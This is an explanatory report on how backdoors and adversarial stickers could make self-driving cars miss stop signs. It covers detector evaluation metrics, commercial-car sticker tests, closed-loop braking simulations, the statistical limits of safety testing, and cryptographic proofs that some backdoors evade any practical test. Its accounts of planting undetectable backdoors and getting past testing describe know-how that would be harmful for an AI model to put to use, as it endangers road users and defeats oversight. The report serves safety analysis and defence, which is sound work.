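The 2022 study evaluated its attack by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. To get the average precision for one class, a tester gradually lowers the confidence threshold and averages the precision over the whole range of recall. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes, and often also over several standards for how closely a box must fit the object.

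False boxes therefore lower average precision even if the detector misses nothing. Suppose a detector finds all 100 stop signs in a test set but also draws a false box, with slightly higher confidence, beside each one. About half of its boxes are wrong at every confidence threshold, so its average precision is about 50%.

*BadDet+* found a more extreme case in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The 2022 attack cut the mAP of FCOS from 37.6% on clean images to 4.9% on triggered ones, but only 28.7% of triggered objects disappeared. The fall in mAP therefore greatly overstates disappearance. Much of the gap probably comes from the duplicate and misplaced boxes this attack produces, although the mAP test also put a trigger on every object in the image at once.

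The score is still useful for checking a detector's accuracy on clean images. The new disappearance attack lowered it from 55.3% to 54.0% on Faster R-CNN, a drop a buyer could easily overlook. On DINO, where physical triggers worked best, it fell from 59.3% to 53.2%. A buyer who can compare the detector with a model of the same design that has no backdoor should question a six-point drop.

### Limits of the new evidence

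*BadDet+* assumes that the attacker controls training. The attack alters the data and also changes the training loss to penalize the network for assigning high confidence to a triggered object's correct class. A malicious supplier of pretrained weights or an insider with access to the training code could do this, but an outsider who can only add images to a dataset could not.

The researchers argue that data poisoning alone is too unreliable for disappearance attacks. A detector makes so many background predictions for every image that a few objects relabelled as background have little influence on training. Poisoning more of the data did not solve this without badly damaging the detector's normal accuracy. They found that poisoning alone could work for misclassification on DINO and YOLOv5, but only when it affected more than half of the images.

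The figures also cover broad classes of traffic signs, not stop signs alone. A stop sign could share a class with other signs that give orders, so a detection could count as correct even if the detector hadn't recognized the sign as a stop sign. Stop signs might also be easier or harder to hide than the average sign because of their unusual shape, but these tests don't show which.

There is also little evidence about distant signs. In the edited images, the trigger was a tenth as wide as the sign, and the researchers left out signs less than 40 pixels across because the trigger would have been narrower than 4 pixels. With the camera in the earlier example, that excludes stop signs beyond about 38 metres. The results on photographs are not broken down by distance.

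The choice of a blue trigger probably didn't exaggerate the danger. When the researchers trained separate FCOS and DINO models with squares of five different colours, the blue square least often made the models miss objects in edited images.

### What a credible physical test should report

A physical test should report results by sign and by approach, as well as by frame. One hundred consecutive frames of the same sign are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than images of 100 different signs. If a trigger works on 17 of 20 independent approaches, the observed rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. Reporting results by approach shows this uncertainty. Stop signs need their own figures because an average over all signs could hide a problem with them.

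Results also need to be split by distance, for example into 10-metre bins, with the number of signs in each. An average over the whole approach could look reassuring even if the detector missed every sign at the distance where the car needs to start braking. It could also look alarming when the trigger worked only at close range. (Even a complete set of detection rates doesn't settle whether the car drives through, which depends on the rest of the vehicle.)

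A test report should state the trigger's position, the lighting and the viewing angle in each test, and whether the backdoor's training used the same conditions. Some tests should use conditions that differ from those in training. For a misclassification attack, the report should give both the attack success rate and the true detection rate at the confidence threshold the car uses, and ideally also the share of signs that received only the wrong label.

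To measure a backdoor's effect, testers should also run the same footage, with and without the trigger, through a clean model, which has the same design but no backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a sticker, and the clean model misses 5% of signs without it and 15% of signs with it, while the backdoored model misses 6% and 76%. The sticker raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points in the clean model and 70 in the backdoored one, so the backdoor accounts for about 60 points, not the 70 a tester would attribute to it without the comparison.

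## If the detector misses the sign, does the car drive through it?

A car can stop correctly at a sign that its detector missed in many frames. The detector only has to find the sign often enough for the software to accept it, and early enough for the car to brake. (Finding the sign doesn't guarantee a stop either, as Waymo's school bus recall showed.)

At 30 miles per hour, a camera running at 20 frames a second takes about 45 pictures of a sign while the car drives from 45 metres away to 15. Once a tracker with Apollo's settings is following a sign, it drops the sign only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is one in a million. The chance rises to about 5% at a 60% miss rate and about 53% at a 90% miss rate. Misses do more harm before the tracker has accepted the sign, because it needs four detections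 in a row to accept it.

A sticker tends to work over a particular stretch of road, though, so the misses come one after another rather than at random. A slower car captures more frames on that stretch. If a sticker hides the sign for 3 metres, the detector misses it in 4 or 5 consecutive frames at 30 miles per hour, but in about 13 at 10 miles per hour. The 2022 survey *SoK* found this effect in a simulated test of stop sign attacks. At 10 miles per hour, one attack hid the sign for so many consecutive frames that the tracker could eventually delete the sign.

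### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks could hide signs from cars that people can buy. They chose three sticker attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that had already fooled some models they weren't designed on. All three are adversarial examples, so they need no backdoor. The researchers computed each sticker pattern using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove four recent cars past the altered signs. They call the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers.

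C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two detectors, gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign meant before the car passed the sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations the attack never worked. In the other two it worked all three times, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on models the attacks weren't designed for. One of those papers had also reported fooling a commercial car, but its attack, FTE, failed on all four cars here.

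Three tries are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. But 84 failures without a success are good evidence that these stickers rarely work on cars whose models the attacker has never seen. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test.

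### Cars that remember signs

The same study found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, which the researchers call spatial memorization. They parked each car, placed a sign in view for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, while C1 never did. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

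| Car and sign | Remembers the sign? | Attack combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the cars read stop signs, and both successful attacks were on the one with a memory. A car with a memory can therefore still miss a stop sign. If an attack hides the sign for the whole approach, the car has no earlier detection to use. These results don't show that memory makes a car easier to fool, because C1 and C2 probably also have different detectors.

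Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked. It may well have helped C2, C3 and C4, but it can't explain why all six combinations failed on C1. A simpler explanation is that stickers computed on one model often don't work on another. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same car with its memory on and off, which only the manufacturer could easily do.

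The researchers' scoring may also have made C1's lack of memory look less important. They counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. C1 could therefore have detected the sign briefly and then forgotten it, and the attack would still have counted as a failure.

The cars drove at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where the tests took place. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. This made the attacks harder, because a car that can memorize a sign within a second had many more chances to do so than it would on a road. The researchers also recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it would have braked.

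### The chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach

Researchers usually report the share of frames in which an attack hides the sign. That average can be very misleading if the car remembers signs it has detected. Wang, Xie and colleagues give the example of an attack that always hides the sign in one half of the approach and never in the other. Its average is 50%, but the attack always fails because the car detects the sign in the other half and remembers it.

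They propose a different measure, SysHA, which estimates the chance that an attack hides the sign all the way. It uses five quantities:

- d is the distance at which the detector normally starts to find the sign.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest time in which the car can detect a sign and store it.
- n is the number of equal segments into which the researchers divided the road when they measured the attack.
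- f_i is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack hid the sign.

In the time t the car travels a distance of v × t, so over the whole approach it gets d/(vt) chances to store the sign. The attack has to succeed at every one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability of this is the product of the hiding rates for all of them. Each measured segment contains d/(nvt) chances, so its hiding rate appears in the product that many times:

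SysHA = f_1^(d/(nvt)) × f_2^(d/(nvt)) × … × f_n^(d/(nvt))

Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres a second) needs half a second to store a sign. It gets one chance every 6.7 metres, or five chances if it normally detects the sign from 33.5 metres away. If the attack's success rate is measured in five equal segments of that distance, each segment contains one chance, so the exponent on each segment's rate is 1. An attack that hides the sign 60% of the time in each segment then has a 0.6^5, or 8%, chance of hiding it throughout the approach. That overall chance is 59% if the rate per segment is 90%, and 90% if the rate per segment is 98%.

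Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that create false signs, because the car only has to be fooled once. In the same example, a phantom sign that appears 10% of the time in each segment has a 41% chance of entering memory. This fits a later test on two commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false speed limit and children-crossing signs fooled the cars in 97% of runs, with the memory cleared between runs.

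The result depends heavily on t, the time the car takes to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. In the parked-car tests, one second was enough, but the true value could be much lower. At 30 miles per hour, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames over 30 metres has a 79% chance of overall success if storing the sign takes a second, but only about a 1% chance if it takes a single frame. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore averaged over 20 values of t, from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

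By this measure, RP2's success rate on YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for, fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%.

RP2's original 56.8% was also less impressive than it looks, because YOLO v2 misses many distant signs even without a sticker, as Wang, Luo and colleagues had found.

| Distance (m) | Missed without a sticker (%) | Missed with the RP2 sticker (%) |
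|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0 | 41.8 |
| 5–10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10–15 | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| 15–20 | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| 20–25 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 25–30 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 49.6 | 56.8 |

The sticker added only 7 percentage points to the average, all of it within 10 metres of the sign. Beyond 10 metres, the detector did slightly better with the sticker than without it.

### Why a backdoor could do better than a sticker

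SysHA multiplies the hiding rates on the assumption that the segments are independent. That may be roughly right for a sticker whose effect varies with small changes in angle and light, but it is a poor assumption for a backdoor, because every miss has the same cause. The detector may miss the sign in every segment if the trigger is present and the model recognises it, and may find the sign in every segment otherwise.

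A backdoor could hide the sign completely on 60% of approaches and not at all on the rest. The average hiding rate in each of the five segments would be 60%, as in the worked example, but the car would miss the sign entirely on 60% of approaches instead of 8%.

Most real backdoors probably fall between these extremes. In the *BadDet+* photographs, the new disappearance attack made Faster R-CNN miss 62% of signs that had a physical trigger. If that rate applied independently in each of five segments, the sign would stay hidden on 9% of approaches. If all the misses fell on the same approaches, it would stay hidden on 62%. The published results don't show which figure is closer, because they don't follow individual signs from far away to close up.

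The 6.67% success rate in the tests on commercial cars is an even weaker guide to how often a backdoor would work. The stickers in those tests had to fool models that the attackers had never seen, which is probably why most of them failed. A backdoor doesn't have that problem, because training has already built the response to the trigger into the car's model.

Memory could still defeat a backdoor whose trigger works only at close range. With the camera in the earlier example, a stop sign at 40 metres is 38 pixels wide, while a sticky note on it is only about 4. At that distance, a good detector might find the sign without recognising the trigger, and the car would then keep the sign in memory.

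Printed adversarial stickers can lose most of their effect over a short distance. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put stickers on a stop sign in front of a small research vehicle. At 30 centimetres, the largest stickers cut the detector's confidence from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 90 centimetres, they lowered it by no more than 0.013. The vehicle was stationary, and the researchers left braking tests for later.

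A large object near the sign, or an arrangement of objects, might be recognisable from as far away as the sign, in which case memory would offer little protection.

Misclassification can also cause a memory to store the wrong sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't test this, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the detector reads "stop" at 40 metres and "speed limit" from 25 metres onwards, a car that keeps its first reading would still have the stop sign, while a car that uses its latest reading would lose it. If the car kept both, the planner would need a rule for choosing between them.

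### Detecting the sign in time to brake

SysHA gives a car full credit for a detection anywhere before the sign. But a car that first detects a stop sign from 5 metres away can display it and still be unable to stop. The distance a car needs for braking is

v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 30 miles per hour and a gentle 3 metres per second squared, this is 13.4² / 6, or about 30 metres. Braking twice as hard halves the distance. Wang, Luo and colleagues used 3.4 metres per second squared as a safe deceleration and 6.0 as the maximum, and the table adds both. It treats the sign as standing at the stop line.

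| Speed (mph) | Distance at 3.0 m/s² (m) | Distance at 3.4 m/s² (m) | Distance at 6.0 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 26 | 15 |
| 35 | 41 | 36 | 20 |

The 15-metre braking distance given earlier for 30 miles per hour therefore assumes very hard braking. If the car detects the sign between 15 and 30 metres away, it still has room to stop, but not gently.

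The software also needs time before the brakes come on. The tracker takes four frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels nearly 3 metres. If storing the sign in memory takes a second and the planner waits for it, the car travels another 13 metres. The detector would then have to find the sign from well over 40 metres away for the car to stop gently.

In the worked example, the car has five chances to store the sign between 33.5 metres and the stop line, but only the first comes early enough for a gentle stop. An attack that hides the sign 60% of the time in each segment therefore has a 60% chance of preventing a gentle stop, but only an 8% chance of keeping the sign off the display.

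A late detection is still better than none. If a car at 30 miles per hour brakes as hard as it can from 10 metres before the line, it crosses the line at about 17 miles per hour and stops 5 metres beyond it. That is a traffic violation and could cause a crash, but it is less dangerous than crossing the junction at full speed. So *SoK* recorded how far past the line each car went, as well as how often cars crossed it.

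The tests on commercial cars couldn't reveal late detections. At 5 miles per hour a car needs less than a metre to stop, so almost any detection before the sign would have been early enough.

### Simulated drives past attacked signs

Researchers use closed-loop tests to find out whether a car drives through the stop sign. In these tests, the software's decisions move the car, which changes what its sensors detect next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed recording, and its decisions have no effect.

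Wang, Luo and colleagues built a closed-loop test of stop sign attacks in 2023. They filmed the altered signs the same way as the unaltered one, then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard steering and speed controllers. The simulator removed the stop sign from the detector's output as often as the detector had missed it on the real road.

Five pairings of a published attack with a detector were tested at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed, and none made the car cross the stop line. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and in 71% for the most effective pairing, but in each case the tracker was following the sign before the car reached its braking distance. SIB, for example, hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 53% of frames overall, but in fewer than 10% between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake.

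The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks, using an approach they call SysAdv, to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line. It excludes speeds at which the car also ran signs that had no sticker.

| Detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack (%) | Redesigned attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
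| YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

On YOLO v5, the redesigned attack hid the stop sign in an average of 62% of frames, up from 41% with the original attack. That modest increase was enough to raise the average rate at which the car ran the sign from zero to about 70%.

The car's braking limit also affected the results. The table shows attacks on a car that could brake at the maximum rate. At 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations with maximum braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware.AI's. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs across all the settings they tried.

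These simulations removed detections at random, so they would underestimate a backdoor that hides the sign for whole approaches, as SysHA would. A proper test would have to replay whole approaches or run the detector inside the simulator.

A later survey of sensor attacks, also titled *SoK* (2025), concludes that misdetected signs lead to braking errors or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. It also notes that real driving systems such as Apollo switch between several algorithms depending on the situation, while simplified test systems do not. Both points are reasons to doubt that a high miss rate will translate directly into crashes. But an attacker can still choose a junction where a missed sign is dangerous.

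### If the planner never learns about the sign

A car that misses a stop sign might still slow down for the junction because it detects cross traffic or road markings. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *TrafficSignBench* on how much such cues help. They trained a planner to obey 34 kinds of traffic sign in a simulator, then removed the information about which sign was which, leaving the signs in the scene as unidentified objects.

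Across 580 pairs of runs, the planner's compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. For priority signs, which govern who goes first at junctions, roundabouts and crossings, it fell from 71.4% to 18.5%. The exception was a pedestrian crossing sign, which the planner obeyed every time in both conditions because it could use the road markings and the pedestrians.

This suggests that a planner trained to rely on signs usually can't make up for losing them. In the test, the planner received sign information directly from the simulator, not from a detector, so the result applies to a sign that perception misses for the whole approach. It doesn't cover a car with another source of information, such as a stored map.

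Overall driving scores can hide the fact that a car ran a stop sign. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end driving models in the CARLA simulator, using a common scoring system that multiplies the score by 0.8 when a car runs a stop sign. A car that runs one stop sign but otherwise completes its route without fault scores 80%. Anyone using these scores to judge a backdoor also needs a separate count of the stop signs the car ran.

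### Driving tests with backdoors

The sign detector experiments described earlier measured the output of backdoored models on photographs and videos, not whether a car stopped. Two later studies link a backdoor to driving decisions, though neither involves a stop sign.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) put a backdoor in a video world model, which predicts how a road scene will develop over the next few frames. A separate module uses those predictions to plan the car's path. The trigger was an approaching delivery rider in yellow, and the rider vanished from the backdoored model's predictions in 92.5% of triggered tests. In 90.3%, the planning module planned to keep going when the car should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred together in 86.2%.

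The researchers had not altered the planning module's training data, so the results show that an error in one learned component can pass straight into the planned path. Unlike the modular system that Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated, this one had no separate tracker to keep the rider on a list of objects. But the test was open-loop, so the 86.2% measures how often the system planned an unsafe path, not how often a car would crash. A real car would make new predictions as it approached the rider, and one correct prediction might be enough to make it brake.

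Closed-loop results can differ a lot from open-loop ones. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, without backdoors, and found that errors in the planned path didn't fully predict the effect on safety. Some kinds of incident became less common under attack because one failure could prevent another. The newer version resisted the attacks better, but it often left the road when not under attack.

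In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), researchers corrupted the data that cars share about nearby objects, so that a stopped vehicle appeared to be out of the way. The simulated car braked late in 4 of 10 cases and without such a delay in the other six. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 kilometres per hour a tenth of a second before impact. Again there was no backdoor, but the failure resembles a disappearance attack.

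Chen and colleagues did run closed-loop tests with a backdoor, the one triggered by the movements of nearby vehicles. Besides their main agent, they tested one trained to copy recorded drives. On easy maps, the trigger raised that second agent's failure rate from 33% to 90%. The trigger made no clear difference on hard maps, where the agent failed on 35% of trips without it and 31% with it.

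## Why can a backdoored model pass ordinary safety tests?

A test measures how a model behaves in the conditions the testers sampled. If those conditions don't include the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one, no matter how many signs are tested. A good result is still evidence about the sampled conditions, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is.

### What a test without failures can show

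Suppose a car has a probability p of missing the stop sign on each approach, and the approaches are independent. The chance that it reads all n signs in a test is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

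By the rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in 3,000 approaches can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934.

The same arithmetic shows why road testing takes so long. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

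Carmakers also use this reasoning in formal safety work. An annex to the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 uses it to work out how far to test an emergency braking system, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The calculation assumes that failures are independent and happen at a constant average rate. That may be reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can make failures happen at a chosen place and time.

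The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a condition occurs at one stop sign in a million, a test needs about three million encounters for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A fleet of 100 cars, each passing 100 stop signs a day, would take about 300 days to reach that many encounters.

Even if a test includes the condition, engineers may not notice it. On average it would occur three times in those three million encounters. If the detector also misses one sign in 1,000 for ordinary reasons, engineers would have about 3,000 other misses to look through.

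An attacker's trigger, such as a distinctive sticker, may never occur naturally. No amount of ordinary driving would then reveal the backdoor. But once the attacker puts the sticker on one stop sign, every car that approaches that sign encounters the trigger. The miss rate measured in testing could be accurate for normal roads and still not predict how often cars miss that sign.

A carmaker that tests two detectors separately and uses both in the car can multiply their bounds only if the detectors fail independently. If each reads 1,000 signs without a miss, each has a bound of 3 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gives 9 in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes an earlier result that doesn't assume independence. For a system that fails only when both parts fail, the 2,000 separate tests support a bound of 3 in 2,000, the same as 2,000 tests of the whole system. Two detectors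 trained on the same poisoned images could easily miss the same sign, so the weaker bound is safer to use.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers can list the conditions that might matter and create them on a test track or in a simulator, rather than wait for rare ones to occur. If a backdoor responds to dust storms, a test plan that includes dust could reveal it in an afternoon, while ordinary driving might take years.

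A small plan for stop signs might look like this:

| Condition | Examples | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | On a post, on a school bus, on a road worker's paddle, partly hidden | 4 |
| Distance | Five 10-metre bins | 5 |
| Lighting | Noon, low sun, dusk, street lights, headlights only | 5 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow, dust | 5 |
| Nearby object | None, parked van, cyclist, traffic cone and six others | 10 |
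| Sensor state | Clean, wet, dirty, slightly misaligned | 4 |

Covering every combination would take 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 20,000 tests. At ten minutes each, they would fill more than 400 eight-hour days. Adding ten possible positions for the nearby object would raise the total to 200,000 tests.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appears in at least one. The plan has 441 pairs (fog with a cyclist, for example, or dusk with a dirty lens), and each test covers 15 of them. 50 carefully chosen tests can cover them all. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because ten objects and five kinds of weather make 50 pairs, and each test covers only one of those.

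Pairwise testing works well for faults that depend on one or two conditions. It can miss a backdoor that needs three, such as a parked van beside the sign at dusk in the rain. There are 250 combinations of object, lighting and weather, and 50 tests can include at most 50 of them. Covering larger combinations quickly becomes expensive:

| Conditions that must appear in every combination | Minimum number of tests |
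|---|---|
| Any two | 50 |
| Any three | 250 |
| Any four | 1,250 |
| Any five | 5,000 |
| All six | 20,000 |

Even running all 20,000 tests would cover only the values on the list. If the trigger is a person holding an umbrella and nobody listed umbrellas, no test will include it. Unlisted triggers are probably a bigger problem than the number of combinations, because an attacker can choose from an almost unlimited range of objects and markings.

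Running each combination once may not be enough either. In the *BadDet+* photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 62% of the signs with a physical trigger. If a backdoor worked that often, a single test with the right trigger would fail to reveal it 38% of the time. Three independent tests would cut that to about 5%.

Testers can try to learn more from each test by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this for collision avoidance. Each passed test raises confidence in the vehicle across a range of similar situations, and this range is smaller for harder tests. The method then combines the ranges into an overall confidence level.

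This assumption is sensible for ordinary driving ability, since a car that avoids a collision at 30 miles per hour will probably also avoid one at 29. But a backdoor can make two situations turn out differently even if they differ only by a small sticker. The method also takes no samples from situations it classes as trivial, where the car has to do little or nothing, and treats them as free of risk. A backdoor could activate just as well in an easy situation as in a hard one.

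Testers also have no agreed point at which to stop. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a call for a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop scenario testing and for estimating the remaining risk.

### Searching for failures automatically

A search tool can use the result of each step to choose the next one, instead of following a fixed list. It needs a score that measures how close the car is to failing, and it looks for actions that make the score worse.

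*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether such a tool could find a backdoor. The backdoors were in vehicle controllers, which carry out the planner's decisions, so the results don't directly concern perception. The researchers tampered with the driving data used to tune two common types of controller, PID and LQR. In the cruise control tests, the trigger was a vehicle ahead speeding up and slowing down in a particular rhythm.

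When the attacker's car could accelerate at 3.5 metres per second squared or more, the trigger caused a crash in every simulated test. With gentler acceleration, it caused crashes in 33% of tests with the PID controller and 78% with the LQR controller. Tests of controllers without the backdoor produced no crashes.

The researchers then let Acero, a leading search tool, control the attacker's car. It found one crash in 30 trials with the PID controller and none in 30 trials with the LQR controller. The searches took about 30 hours in total.

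Acero did badly because at each step of its search it chooses the action that most reduces the time to collision. To trigger this backdoor, the attacker has to let the time to collision rise for a while before it falls sharply, so Acero kept rejecting the moves that would have led to a crash.

With only 30 trials, the result for the LQR controller is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10% per trial, by the rule of three. One crash might be enough to make an engineer investigate, so the PID result is partly a success for the tool. A search that used a different score or tried longer sequences of actions might do better.

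A sign detector could be harder to search in this way. If it reads a stop sign with 0.93 confidence whatever the testers put nearby, the score doesn't help them choose which object to try next. Testers can get more information from tools that examine the model's internal calculations. A controller also has only a few adjustable numbers, and engineers can calculate how strongly it responds to every rhythm, but they can't calculate a detector's response to every image a camera might take.

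### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Cryptographers have proved that better tests and faster computers can't find every backdoor, though they would find more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) contains two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see and which models they cover.

One result applies to any classifier if the tester can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

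The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and changes the answer when an input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the backdoored and original models give different answers. The checker is not hidden, though, so someone who inspects the model's weights might find it.

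*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* also shows that an attacker can build such a network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning would therefore not remove the backdoor.

This attack would be difficult to use on a road. A signature normally stops being valid if a single bit changes, and a camera never records a scene exactly the same way twice. The paper suggests using error-correcting codes to tolerate some changes, but doesn't test this with a camera. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) got a signature backdoor to work in image classifiers, but checking the signatures took a lot of extra computation, which would be a drawback in a car that must process many images a second.

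The other result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. But it covers only two simple types of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with those random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that the attacker can later use to change the model's answers.

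Finding the pattern is as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier feature networks, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and are also the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For random ReLU networks, the problem is sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint signal in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another unproved conjecture, that it is hard to find a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

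An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily a powerful one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to the input than the backdoor provides. Their own construction works in deep networks, gives the attacker a provable advantage, and is harder to detect, since even unlimited computing power would barely help. However, the network's first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must meet strict mathematical conditions. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which isn't quite the same as making the network miss a stop sign.

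Other researchers have studied models closer to those that companies use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a form of undetectability for backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, and their experiments include German traffic signs. The backdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

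The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) criticise this comparison because ordinary training wouldn't produce the noisy model. They built backdoors in two modern types of image classifier without assuming this noise, but they only conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable.

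If their cryptographic assumptions hold, these proofs rule out a general test that catches every backdoor in every model. A carmaker that doesn't trust its supplier can't rely on inspecting the finished model alone. None of the proofs covers an object detector that has to find signs in a street scene, or a physical trigger filmed from a moving car, so they don't show that the backdoors in the stop sign experiments are undetectable.

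*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only supply false labels can't get this kind of protection. The network can acquire the backdoor only by learning to recognise the trigger from the labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of examples can train another network to recognise it too.

This is reassuring about dishonest labelling contractors but of limited use to testers, because the defender needs labelled examples that contain the trigger, and a tester who had those would already know that something was wrong. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or design training images around a secret. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of network.

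### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are any germs on them. The paper credits this analogy to Or Zamir.

The 2022 paper already discussed two ways to do this. One is to make the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from, since the attacker tampers with those. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also doesn't help much if the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise and there is no agreed procedure.

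Another defence is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to several copies of an input, runs the model on each and combines the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. A sticker completely changes the part of the image it covers, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide much of the sign as well.

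Goldwasser, Shafer and their colleagues identify a more basic weakness in smoothing, which assumes that the model is right about most inputs close to the one being checked. An attacker can make the model wrong about all of those nearby inputs. The team therefore queries the model on random inputs that may be far from that input, and uses the results to work out the right answer for the suspicious input.

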